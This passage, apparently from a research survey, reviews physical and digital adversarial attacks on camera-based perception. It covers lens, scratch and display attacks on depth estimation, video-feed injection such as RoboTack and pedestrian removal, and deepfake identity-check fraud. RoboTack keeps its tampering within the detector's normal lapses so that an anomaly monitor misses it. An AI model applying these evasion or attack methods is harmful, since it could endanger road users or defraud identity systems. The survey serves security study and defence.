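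In the physical tests, a phone camera with a narrow stripe filmed printed signs indoors. The attack succeeded in 78% of 1,630 frames in one set of videos and 96% of 4,772 frames in another. In the first set, the share of successful frames ranged from 45% at 7.0 metres to 93% at 5.8 metres. With real signs outdoors, the attack succeeded in 88% of frames.

### An extra lens that changes distances

Monocular depth estimation means judging distance from a single camera's image. Geometry alone can't determine distance from one image, so models learn to use clues such as an object's size, its shading and where it meets the road.

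*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits size as a clue to distance. A concave lens in front of the camera makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, while a convex lens makes them look larger and nearer. The attacker fixes the lens in a holder a few centimetres from the camera and can then leave. They need to know the camera's focal length to predict the effect, but they don't need to know anything about the depth model.

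Let D be the object's true distance, g the gap between the two lenses, c the camera's focal length and F the focal length of the concave lens, written as a positive number. For distant objects, Zhou and colleagues' formula comes to approximately

> expected distance = D × (1 + (g − c)/F)

With F = 20 cm, g = 12 cm and c = 2.6 cm, the formula predicts that a car 9 metres away should appear about 13.2 metres away, an increase of 47%. The measured increases were smaller. The lens raised the depth model's estimate from 8.6 to 10.6 metres (23%) on a test vehicle's roof camera, and from 9.9 to 13.6 metres (37%) on an iPhone.

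Zhou and colleagues report average errors of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These errors measure how far the model's estimate was from the distance the attacker intended, so a lower figure is better for the attacker but doesn't show how large the shift was. When the concave lens was 2 cm from the camera, the formula predicted a change of only about 3% or less, so a model could come close to that target just by working normally. Without any added lens, the model's estimates were already wrong by almost 8% on average.

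Convex lenses were less predictable because they often blurred the image. In one test, a lens should have made a car 6 metres away look 1.7 metres away, but the model estimated 15.6 metres. The average for convex lenses excludes this test and others in which a separate detector could no longer find the car.

### A display that changes with the scene

Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, built a device that, unlike a film or lens, can adapt to what is in front of the camera. It uses a small screen and a partly reflective piece of glass to lay coloured dots over the camera's view. A second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS unit with a map of traffic signs, identifies the next sign, and the device displays a pattern designed for it. The device can switch the pattern off at other times. The attacker doesn't have to stay nearby, but the device has to stay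 on the camera, where someone could find it.

To design the patterns, Han and colleagues displayed 10,000 random arrangements of dots, recorded how each one appeared in the camera's image, and trained a neural network to predict how new arrangements would appear. The patterns worked only on the camera they were made for, and designing them required access to the target model or a similar one.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on a Raspberry Pi camera, using model traffic signs about 3 cm wide placed up to 47 cm away, equivalent to 12 metres for a full-size sign. Indoors, the attack made a traffic sign classifier mislabel every frame at light levels up to 600 lux and 89% of frames at 3,000 lux, roughly the level at noon on an overcast day. Two object detectors were harder to fool in bright light. With a dark filter that blocked about 90% of the light, the attack also worked in direct sunlight.

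An earlier attack, which projected patterns onto signs, worked only up to 120 lux. A projector has to compete with the daylight falling on the sign, whereas the display sends its light straight into the lens. But the experiments also made the attack easier by fixing the camera's exposure and colour settings, which many cameras adjust automatically. The model signs appeared the same size in the image as a distant sign would, but the experiments did not reproduce the view from a moving car.

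The results also depended on which model the patterns were designed for. Patterns designed for the classifier fooled one detector in 98% of frames at 120 lux but only 33% at 600 lux. Patterns designed for the detectors almost never fooled the classifier.

### Scratches that need a light to work

Films, lenses and displays leave an object on the camera that somebody could notice and remove. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH that leaves only a scratch, which looks like ordinary wear. The picture looks normal until a small, bright light, such as an approaching car's headlights or sunlight reflecting off its bodywork, shines through the scratched area. The scratch then scatters some of the light into a streak across the image. If the streak crosses the car, it can change the edges and contrast that a depth model uses to estimate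 distance.

The attacker needs to be alone with the camera for about as long as a car is parked or being serviced. They scratch the lens or its transparent cover and don't have to return. They need approximate details of the camera, such as its focal length and aperture, and a similar depth model to test scratch designs on. They don't need gradients or access to the car's software.

The attacker has very little control over the streak, because each scratch is a straight line and they can choose only its angle and position. Most tests used two scratches, so the attacker had four values to choose. The streak forms around the point on the scratch's line that is closest to the light in the image. If the light is the target car's headlight, the streak moves with the car.

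Because the scratch is so close to the lens, it is far out of focus, much like a dot on a lens sticker. This blur determines the streak's length. For distant scenes, He and colleagues' formula comes to approximately

> streak length on the sensor = A × f / s

where A is the width of the aperture, f is the focal length and s is the distance from the scratch to the lens. In their camera, these were about 3.0, 8.5 and 13 mm, which gives a streak 2 mm long on the sensor. If the scratch were 20 mm from the lens, the streak would be about 35% shorter. An attacker who misjudges this distance will therefore get a different streak from the one they designed.

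He and colleagues first simulated the attack on 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. For each short sequence showing the same vehicle, a search program tried 100 designs and chose the one that changed the estimated distance most. The table gives the average results at night for three depth models, as percentages of the vehicle's true distance. A negative number means the vehicle appeared nearer.

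| Depth model | Error without scratches | Change from random scratches | Change when designed to look nearer | Change when designed to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.2% | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | +13.9% | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.9% | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The claim that SLASH can make vehicles appear up to 32% nearer or 36% farther away comes from the two largest changes. Both figures are relative to the model's usual estimate. Because md4all normally overestimated distances at night, the 32% change made vehicles appear only about 19% nearer than they were. The change for MonoDepth2 was slightly smaller, but it added to an existing underestimate, so vehicles appeared about 40% nearer than they were.

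Random scratches changed the estimates by 3–8%, so ordinary damage could also cause errors. Designed scratches had a larger effect in every case and changed daytime estimates by 5–20%.

He and colleagues also tested three detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. The scratches changed their distance estimates by at most 8.5%, possibly because these detectors rely on typical vehicle sizes. In daytime, the scratches also made them miss 5–8% of the vehicles they had previously detected.

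### Do the same scratches work on other cars and models?

An attacker has to make the scratches before the camera records a particular car. The researchers therefore designed scratches on one set of scenes and tested them on others, with different vehicles at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their original effect, with a median of about 62%. The attack can work on cars the attacker has never seen, but its strength is hard to predict.

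Scratches designed for one depth model also affected the others, but the direction of the error depended on the model under attack. At night, scratches designed for either of the other two models increased DCPI-Depth's estimates of the distance to vehicles. Transferred scratches reduced the estimates of MonoDepth2 and md4all, and those designed for DCPI-Depth reduced md4all's by 23.7%. These results come from the more effective of two designs in each case. An attacker who guessed the model wrongly might still cause a large error, but couldn't be sure of its direction.

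When He and colleagues applied scratches designed for depth models to the three-dimensional detectors, the distance estimates hardly changed, but the detectors missed 13–52% of the vehicles. A test that measured only distance errors would have made these scratches look almost harmless.

The attacker also has to cut accurately. If the angles were wrong by 5 degrees, the scratches kept at least 76% of their effect in simulation. Larger errors in position almost eliminated the effect in some cases.

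### The scratches on real cameras

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras on a tripod, one just above the other, and put a clear cover in front of each. They scratched one cover by hand, using a utility knife for acrylic and a glass cutter for glass. The scratch designs came from the nuScenes simulations without further adjustment.

For a parked SUV, the effect depended strongly on the angle of the light. At night, the scratches made the SUV look 16.9% farther away when the light was 15 degrees off the camera's axis. When the SUV's headlights pointed straight at the camera, the detector missed it in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames through the clean one. With high beams, the detector missed it in every frame through either cover.

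The researchers then drove the SUV towards the stationary cameras. The scratches had the most effect at distances of 15 to 30 metres. In the strongest daytime case, the depth model estimated about 26 metres through the scratched cover and about 20 metres through the clean one. He and colleagues report shifts of about 4.7 metres during the day and 7.0 metres at night.

This experiment had much better controls than the 2019 sticker trials, because every frame from the scratched camera had a matching clean frame taken at the same time. With clean covers on both, estimates from the two cameras differed by no more than about 1.5% on average during the day, but by 3.3% or 5.7% at night, depending on the model. The scratches had little effect without a light to trigger them. With the scratched cover on and the SUV's lights off at night, the average change was 0.1% for one model and −1.6% for the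 other.

A second camera didn't necessarily correct the error. In another test, He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one side of a commercial stereo camera, which judges distance by comparing two views. The camera reported a surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away.

The main limitation is that nobody drove with a scratched camera. The researchers also placed the covers directly in front of the lenses and didn't test a camera behind a windscreen, where curved glass and a larger gap could change the streaks. Other bright lights can interfere too, because enough extra streaks will hide the one the attacker designed. The tests don't show how a vehicle with lidar or radar would respond to the wrong distance. However, the attack still worked against the image-processing and retraining defences that He and colleagues tried.

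### Light, sound and radio waves from a distance

An attacker with signal access usually has to be nearby when the attack happens, or leave equipment there.

In most lenses, bright light can bounce between the glass surfaces and leave faint extra spots, called ghosts, elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues describe GhostImage, a 2020 attack by Man, Li and Gerdes that uses a projector to turn these ghosts into patterns, such as a false stop sign. It also exploits the camera's automatic exposure. Han and colleagues consider the attack sensitive to surrounding light and difficult to use against a moving camera.

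Other attacks use light without trying to draw a complete object. He et al. describe placing a lens flare over a traffic sign to make a model misread it. Another attack, DoubleStar, shines a separate bright light at each lens of a stereo camera. The system may mistake the two lights for one object and calculate a false distance.

Many image sensors have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, so an attacker can use a flickering light to brighten some rows and miss others. Suppose a sensor reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, and a lamp switches between 1 millisecond on and 1 millisecond off. If each row's exposure is very short, the image will have alternating light and dark bands, each 50 rows high. If each row collects light for exactly 2 milliseconds, every row receives the same amount from the lamp and the bands disappear.

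The attacker therefore needs to know the camera's timing and exposure. They also need to match the flicker to the frame rate, or the bands will drift up or down the image instead of staying on the same object. Researchers have used this method to disrupt whole images and, with laser pulses, to change the apparent colour of a traffic light.

High-dynamic-range cameras capture detail in dark and bright areas by combining several exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) concerns pulsed light aimed at cameras that take these exposures one after another. A short pulse can reach one exposure and miss the rest, so the software combines mismatched images. For example, if it multiplies the brightness of a 1-millisecond exposure by 16 to match a 16-millisecond one, it also multiplies any light the attacker added to the short exposure. How much of that light remains in the final image depends on how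 the software combines the exposures.

Sound can disrupt cameras that use a motion sensor to correct for shaking. Han and colleagues describe an attack by Ji and others in which carefully chosen sounds make this sensor register false movement. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened, which blurs the image. The attacker doesn't need to shine anything into the lens, but the attack depends on the type of stabilisation and motion sensor, and won't work on a camera that has neither.

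Electromagnetic interference from a strong radio signal can create unwanted voltages in a camera's sensor or cables, which may cause stripes, wrong colours or missing parts in the image. The attacker may not need a clear view of the lens, but the signal weakens with distance, and metal shielding can block much of it.

Aiming is a serious problem for attacks that use light. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds. At 30 frames per second, its camera records around 43 frames over that distance and moves almost half a metre between frames. The attacker has to keep the light on a small lens while the angle changes, and the change in angle moves the ghost or flare across the image. A scratch or film doesn't have this problem because it travels with the camera.

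### Attacks that work on only one camera

Two cameras can record the same light or pattern differently, even if they use the same model. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide designed attacks that worked only on the camera they targeted.

The first attack changed the sensor's raw readings before they reached the image signal processor. When the attack targeted one commercial processor, the classifier gave the label the attacker chose for 92% of images. When other processors handled the same altered readings, the attack misled the classifier at most 4.8% of the time. The attack requires access to the sensor's data stream, so its success rate doesn't apply to an attacker outside the camera.

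Their second attack is closer to the physical case. They displayed altered photographs on a monitor and photographed it through two different lenses, using the same image processor. The attacks succeeded about 91% of the time through the intended lens and about 5% through the other. A company that tested these images on the wrong camera could easily conclude they were harmless. But the attacker had to train software to imitate each camera, and computed a new pattern for every photograph.

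The attacks differ a lot in what they demand of the attacker. The table compares their range, aim, persistence and reliability.

| Attack | Range | What the attacker must know or aim | Must they stay? | What limits reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted film | Touching the camera | A similar detector to query | No | Distance to the sign |
| Added lens | Touching the camera | The camera's focal length | No | Blur |
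| Changing display | Touching the camera | The camera, the model and which sign is next | No, but the device must | Bright light, change of model |
| Scratch | Touching the camera | Approximate camera details and a similar model | No | Needs a bright light in the right place |
| Projected ghost or flare | Line of sight | The lens, and where the light will land in the image | Yes, or leave equipment | Daylight, moving camera |
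| Flickering or pulsed light | Line of sight | The camera's timing and exposure | Yes, or leave equipment | Loss of timing or aim |
| Sound | Close enough to disturb the motion sensor | The motion sensor's response | Yes, or leave equipment | Type of stabilisation |
| Radio interference | Close enough to disturb the electronics | The circuit's weak points | Yes, or leave equipment | Distance, shielding |

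### What small pixel limits leave out

An added lens moves parts of the image without adding a new pattern. If it shrinks the picture by a quarter, a bright edge 100 pixels from the centre moves 25 pixels inwards, and the pixels it leaves or reaches may change by almost the full 255 levels. As with stickers, any norm limit loose enough to allow this would also allow changes that leave the network nothing to recognise. Blur causes a similar problem because it can make large changes at sharp edges, even though it only removes detail.

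The streaks from scratches also exceed the usual limits on pixel changes. In He and colleagues' night-time simulations, the scratches that reduced MonoDepth2's distance estimates for vehicles typically changed the image by a root-mean-square of about 11 levels out of 255. Some pixels must have changed by at least that much, which is above the common L∞ budget of 8. Most of the change was probably concentrated in the streaks.

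A standard test also gives the attacker the same budget for every image. But a scratch might change almost nothing in hundreds of frames and then produce a bright streak when a car approaches with its headlights on. Averaging over those frames would make the attack look weak, and a test without bright lights could miss it. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the lights in the scene while keeping the scratch the same.

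Even when an attack stays within a pixel limit, the camera may push it past that limit. Phan and colleagues showed a camera images whose pixel values had been changed by at most 16 out of 255. The camera was connected to a classifier designed to resist changes of that size. Their attack succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with the 26.6% that the classifier's developers had reported for digital attacks. The camera's image processor had amplified the changes beyond 16 before they reached the classifier.

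## What changes when the attacker controls the video stream?

The camera blurs and recolours whatever an attacker adds to a scene with stickers, scratches or lamps. An attacker with stream access changes the image after the camera has captured it, so printing and optics can't weaken the attack. They can also see each frame before deciding how to change it. The standard problem, in which an attacker receives an image x and returns x + d, describes this situation almost exactly.

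### No camera in the way

In *Adversarial camera stickers*, the attack could use only dots that the camera could reproduce, and the same dots had to work on every frame. An attacker who controls the video stream can compute a new change for each frame, which is much easier. Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that small changes were enough to fool a detector on a single image, but a pattern that worked from many viewpoints needed large changes.

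The attack matches the standard problem most closely when the attacker changes the exact numbers that enter the model. If the attacker changes the video earlier in the stream, later steps can still alter the attack. For example, a detector may shrink a video frame to a few hundred pixels across, which averages away fine patterns. But these steps are much more predictable than weather or viewing angle, so an attacker who knows them can allow for them.

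*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) describes an attack very close to the model. It places a universal perturbation in memory beside the image, and the chip that runs the network reads both. The network's first layer only multiplies and adds pixel values, so it doesn't matter whether the chip combines the image and the perturbation before or after this step:

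> w ∗ (x + d) = w ∗ x + w ∗ d

Here w is one of the layer's filters and ∗ is convolution, which slides the filter across the image. The network behaves as if it had received x + d, so software that inspected only the original image would not detect the attack.

HitM, a 2024 attack that Li and colleagues list in their survey of embodied AI, enters the stream earlier, before the computer's operating system processes the camera data. Software on the attacked computer would therefore have no original picture to compare with the altered one. HitM is a white-box attack on object detectors. It was tested on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs, but not on a real vehicle.

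### Why keep the change small?

An attacker who can rewrite every pixel doesn't need a faint perturbation. *Signing Right Away* (2025) warns that a device can accept a completely fabricated video feed as coming from its own camera. An attacker could show a car a recording of an empty road, or show a face recognition system somebody else's face. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about stop signs, which an attacker can knock over instead of subtly altering.

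A fabricated picture also causes a different failure from the usual adversarial example, in which the picture still shows a stop sign but the model misreads it. If the attacker substitutes a picture of an empty road, the model is correct to report an empty road. Even a perfectly robust model would do the same, so digital robustness offers no protection against this attack.

A small norm bound matters only if something is checking the stream, such as a guard watching a monitor or software looking for signs of tampering. These checks can't usually measure the norm ‖d‖, because that requires the original image, which only the attacker has. They can only judge whether a frame looks natural, follows from earlier frames and agrees with other sensors. An attacker who replaces a pedestrian with matching pavement changes the pixel values a lot, yet the result may look more natural than a frame with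 faint noise all over it.

### Malware that waits for the right moment

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020), Jha, Cui and colleagues tested malware called RoboTack that alters a vehicle's camera feed for a few seconds at most. They assumed that the attacker had the driving software's source code and could read and change the live images, but couldn't change the commands sent to the brakes and steering. The target was Apollo, Baidu's driving software, running in a simulator with two cameras and a lidar.

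Driving software tracks objects over time, so one wrong detection rarely matters. Apollo uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The filter is designed for detector errors that are random and average out to zero. RoboTack pushes the detected position in one direction, by no more than one standard deviation of the detector's normal error at each step. Because these errors don't cancel out, twenty of them to the left can make a vehicle seem to be leaving the lane.

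RoboTack uses a small neural network to time its attack. The network takes the car's current safety margin and the other object's relative speed and acceleration, and predicts the margin after an attack lasting k frames. RoboTack finds the smallest k that would make the situation dangerous, but does nothing if the attack would have to last longer than the detector's ordinary lapses.

The table gives the results. Each run is one simulated drive, and the cameras recorded 15 frames per second.

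| Real situation | False impression | Median frames altered | Runs | Emergency braking | "Accidents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead | It disappears | 48 | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Slower car ahead | It leaves the lane | 65 | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | They disappear | 14 | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | They leave the lane | 32 | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
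| Parked car beside the lane | It enters the lane | 48 | 148 | 94.6% | Not applicable |
| Pedestrian beside the lane | They enter the lane | 24 | 135 | 78.5% | Not applicable |

An "accident" in this study isn't necessarily a collision. Jha and colleagues define the safety margin as

> margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

A run counts as an accident whenever the margin between the clear road ahead and the car's stopping distance falls below 4 metres, because the simulator halts when objects get closer than that. If the car had 20 metres of clear road and needed 17 to stop, the run would count as an accident even though the car could stop in time.

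RoboTack caused emergency braking in 75.2% of runs and accidents in 52.6%. When the start and length of each attack were instead chosen at random, in the same scenarios and with the same false impressions, the attacks caused emergency braking in 27.0% of runs and accidents in 5.1%, about a tenth of RoboTack's accident rate. The paper emphasises a less fair comparison, with attacks on random objects at random times. Those caused emergency braking in only 2.3% of runs, but they took place in a different scenario, with mixed traffic.

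A digital robustness score wouldn't predict this difference, because it depends on how many separate images a model gets wrong, not on when the errors happen or whether they are all in the same direction.

A detector that resisted small pixel changes might still have helped, because Jha and colleagues describe the changes as almost invisible, and the attacker could have been forced to make bigger ones. But RoboTack limits the object's apparent position and the length of the attack, rather than pixel values. The researchers also assumed that nothing in the car verified the images, in which case a bigger change might have worked just as well.

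### Removing pedestrians from a roadside camera's video

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from the video of a fixed roadside camera. Cameras like this can feed systems that warn approaching vehicles about people on the road. The attacker can change the video before it reaches the warning system's detector, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

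The attack uses its own detector to find each pedestrian. It then searches back for the most recent frame in which that part of the picture was empty, copies the empty patch over the person and blends the edges.

Hasan and colleagues tested the attack on 191 frames from 28 videos of an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina. The attack succeeded on a frame if the detector no longer found any pedestrians in it. With a recent version of YOLO, it succeeded in 94.48% of frames at 1280 by 720 pixels and 88.96% at 1920 by 1080. With Faster R-CNN, the success rate was between 70.55% and 74.69%. These lower figures probably understate the attack's effectiveness, because Faster R-CNN often misidentified background as pedestrians and continued to do so after the attack replaced that background with more background.

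Other choices favoured the attacker. The success rates leave out frames where the attack found no empty patch. The same detector also appears to have located the pedestrians for the attacker and then checked whether they were gone. A warning system with a different detector might detect people the attacker's detector missed.

The study also shows how misleading a single measure of change can be. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike:

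> PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

In the tests with YOLO, the PSNR for whole frames was about 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels out of 255. Within the replaced areas, the PSNR was about 15.6 decibels, or 42 levels. The change is small when averaged over the whole frame, but far above the common L∞ budget of 8 where the pedestrian stood. Adversarial training within that budget wouldn't make the pedestrian detectable again. A certified patch defence wouldn't either, because the patch covers the whole person and leaves nothing to recognise.

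### What still limits the attacker?

An attacker who controls the video stream has to process each frame quickly enough that nobody notices the delay. Hasan and colleagues' attack took between 74 and 172 milliseconds per frame on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. They cite a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds for safety-critical road messages. The attack averaged just under this limit with YOLO and exceeded it with Faster R-CNN, before counting the warning system's own processing time. At 74 milliseconds per frame, a computer processing one frame at a time would handle about 13 frames per second, less than half the rate of ordinary 30-frame-per-second video. The researchers call this "near real time", but they used stored frames rather than a live feed.

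Time also limits attacks that take many small steps, such as PGD. At 15 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 67 milliseconds. If each step took 10 milliseconds, the attacker would have time for six. Digital robustness is useful because an adversarially trained network usually does better against an attack with fewer steps. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, classified more images correctly after a one-step attack than after twenty steps of PGD.

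The attacker can do much of this work in advance. *TOG* (2020), which describes a family of attacks on real-time object detectors, notes that a universal perturbation computed offline takes almost no computation to apply to live video. Robustness to small changes could still help if the perturbation were faint, but it wouldn't help against recorded footage, which also takes very little computing power to play.

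Errors also have to persist or be consistent with each other over time. Tracking usually corrects brief errors, but it can also prolong them. Li and colleagues' survey describes Tracker Hijacking, an attack that makes a tracker fail for much longer than the few frames it alters. A robust detector could reduce the number of frames in which a small perturbation works, giving the tracker more chances to recover.

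An attacker who removes a pedestrian has to do so in every frame, or the person will flicker in and out of view. Hasan and colleagues tested frames two seconds apart, so their results don't show whether consecutive frames would look consistent. Their method also couldn't be used unchanged on a car, because it needs a stationary camera. A moving camera would have recorded a different background in the earlier frames. Digital robustness doesn't affect either problem.

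Other sensors can contradict the camera. In the RoboTack simulations, Apollo's lidar could detect vehicles at distances where it missed pedestrians. Jha and colleagues say this is why attacks involving vehicles needed more frames and succeeded less often. Counting both kinds of false impression, the accident rate was about 22% in runs with a slower car ahead and 83% in runs with a pedestrian crossing. The lidar made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Making the camera's model more robust doesn't add to this protection when the video is false, because the model may already be reading the video correctly.

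Anomaly detectors look for signs that something is wrong with the images or the objects in them. Hasan and colleagues tried three published models for detecting altered images. The models' accuracy was between about 50% and 55%, when guessing would have given 50%. These models hadn't been trained on this type of forgery, and they judged each frame separately, so a purpose-built detector might do better.

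RoboTack is designed to evade a different kind of monitor, one that checks tracked objects for strange behaviour. Jha and colleagues measured how long YOLO normally failed to detect vehicles and pedestrians during ten minutes of simulated driving. They then kept the gaps caused by the attack within the 99th percentile of these lapses. The worse a detector normally performs, the more easily an attack can pass as an ordinary lapse. Adversarial training could make this problem worse, because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

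Anomaly detection also provides the best argument for small norm bounds under stream access. If a monitor reliably caught large changes, the attacker would have to make small ones, and a robust model could resist those. But the monitor would have to catch every change too large for the model to withstand, and one that worked from whole-frame averages could easily miss an erased pedestrian. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Hasan and colleagues tested a robust model together with a monitor.

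### Falsified video in identity checks

The clearest criminal case is a Chinese tax fraud that began in 2018, in which two people fed generated videos to a face recognition system. According to *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the case record in ATLAS, they bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that the faces in the videos nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, presumably to convince the system that a live person was present. The Shanghai authorities later announced that they had prosecuted the pair.

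Sources disagree about how much money was involved. MITRE (2023), the US research organisation that runs ATLAS, refers to losses of over $77 million, and according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the two people collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. The fraudsters may have made much less than that, because people who sell fake invoices don't necessarily receive their face value.

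AVID lists the case under "adversarial example". This fits Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition, but the attack had little to do with small perturbations. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since the videos did show the victims' faces. The failure was in accepting the videos as live, and resistance to small pixel changes wouldn't have prevented that.

Remote identity checks are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because the customer supplies the camera. A fraudster can modify their own phone in private, whereas someone falsifying a car's video has to get into someone else's machine. The injected video can be a recording, a live face swap or a complete fabrication, as Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* explains.

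ATLAS added a newer example in December 2025. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that staff at iProov, a biometrics company, used face-swap video to pass identity checks under a false identity. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks that financial companies make on new clients. According to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the attack replaced the live feed in software, bypassing the physical camera. This was a demonstration in a test environment. iProov's chief scientist told SecurityBrief US that there had been an "explosion" in ways to attack identity checks over the previous year, but the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

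Fraudsters can sometimes succeed without falsifying a feed. In another ATLAS case, a man photographed himself in wigs, obtained fake driving licences with those pictures, and submitted them with matching selfies to claim unemployment assistance from California's employment department. MITRE records at least 180 fraudulent claims. The authorities approved dozens, and he received at least $3.4 million. The camera worked normally, and the face recognition system correctly matched his selfies to the photographs on the licences.

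Spying through a camera threatens people's privacy but doesn't change what the model receives. The security company Trend Micro found that one face recognition terminal exchanged data with its server without encryption, so someone with access to the network could read the traffic. Spying can still help an attacker prepare to falsify the images or carry out the attack. RoboTack has to read the video to choose when to attack, and Hasan and colleagues' attack needs earlier frames to find an empty background.

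The harm in the two criminal cases was financial. The evidence on physical harm comes from simulated drives and stored video, and neither Jha and colleagues nor Hasan and colleagues cite a confirmed case of falsified camera input injuring anyone. Such a case could be hard to recognise because investigators might mistake an attack like RoboTack for an ordinary detector error.

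## Does a fooled model make a dangerous machine?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab set off a Tesla's windscreen wipers by showing noise to its camera on an electronic display. The software gave a wrong output and the car took a wrong action, but no one was harmed. Most research on attacks measures only wrong outputs, such as a wrong label or distance. A wrong action is something the machine physically does because of that output, like failing to brake, and harm is the injury or loss that may follow. An attack can cause a wrong output without a wrong action if the planner ignores the label, or a wrong action without harm if, for example, the car runs a stop sign at an empty junction.

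### Why stop sign attacks failed in simulated drives

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs using three published attacks: the sticker method that Eykholt's group had extended to detectors, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). They stood the signs beside a road, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance.

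The driving took place in a simulator. As the car approached a stop sign, the researchers randomly discarded detections at the rates they had measured on the road. The remaining detections went to tracking, planning and control software, including a planner from Baidu's Apollo. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, none of the attacks caused a violation. Yet the most successful attack hid the sign from the detector, YOLO v2, 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. That figure is misleading because YOLO v2 never detected even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, so an unaltered sign would have scored about 66% on the same measure.

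The attacks also worked worst at the distances that mattered most. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs

> stopping distance = v² / (2a)

A car braking firmly at 6 m/s² from 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop, so it has to register the sign before it gets that close. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. Tracking then made up for the missed frames. With Apollo's settings, for example, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. If a detector independently misses one frame in ten, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is one in a million.

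Real misses probably cluster, since an angle or reflection that hides a sign in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. The simulation treated frames at the same distance as independent, so it may have underestimated how often long gaps in detection occur.

The finding of no violations also depended on how the car braked. At 35 mph, the FTE sign caused no violations with firm braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with a different set. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, and the attack worked much better on distant signs.

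### Designing the attack around the drive

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over a range of apparent sign sizes, giving each size equal weight. But when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign is small and distant in most of the camera's frames. The sign doubles in apparent size between 40 and 20 metres and again between 20 and 10, but the camera records twice as many frames over the longer stretch. The number of frames in which the sign has apparent width s is proportional to 1/s².

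They weighted the sizes accordingly and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The table shows how often the redesigned signs caused violations, with ten simulated runs per figure. The original versions caused none in the same conditions. Dashes mark speeds the researchers left out because the car didn't reliably stop for an ordinary sign.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
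|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

A faster car was easier to fool because it had to recognise the sign from farther away. But the attacker needed full knowledge of the detector.

One published attack, a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, caused collisions even before the redesign. When the researchers added the patterns digitally to real video, the original led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs and the redesigned one in about 82%. An attack's effect on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the car. It can overstate the danger, but it can also understate it once attackers take the car into account.

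### Four cars on a car park roof

Ningfei Wang, who led the simulation study, also led a test on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models that recognise road signs and display them to the driver. By agreement with the manufacturers, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested.

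The researchers used the same three attacks to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon.

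Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to models they weren't designed for. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both types of sign.

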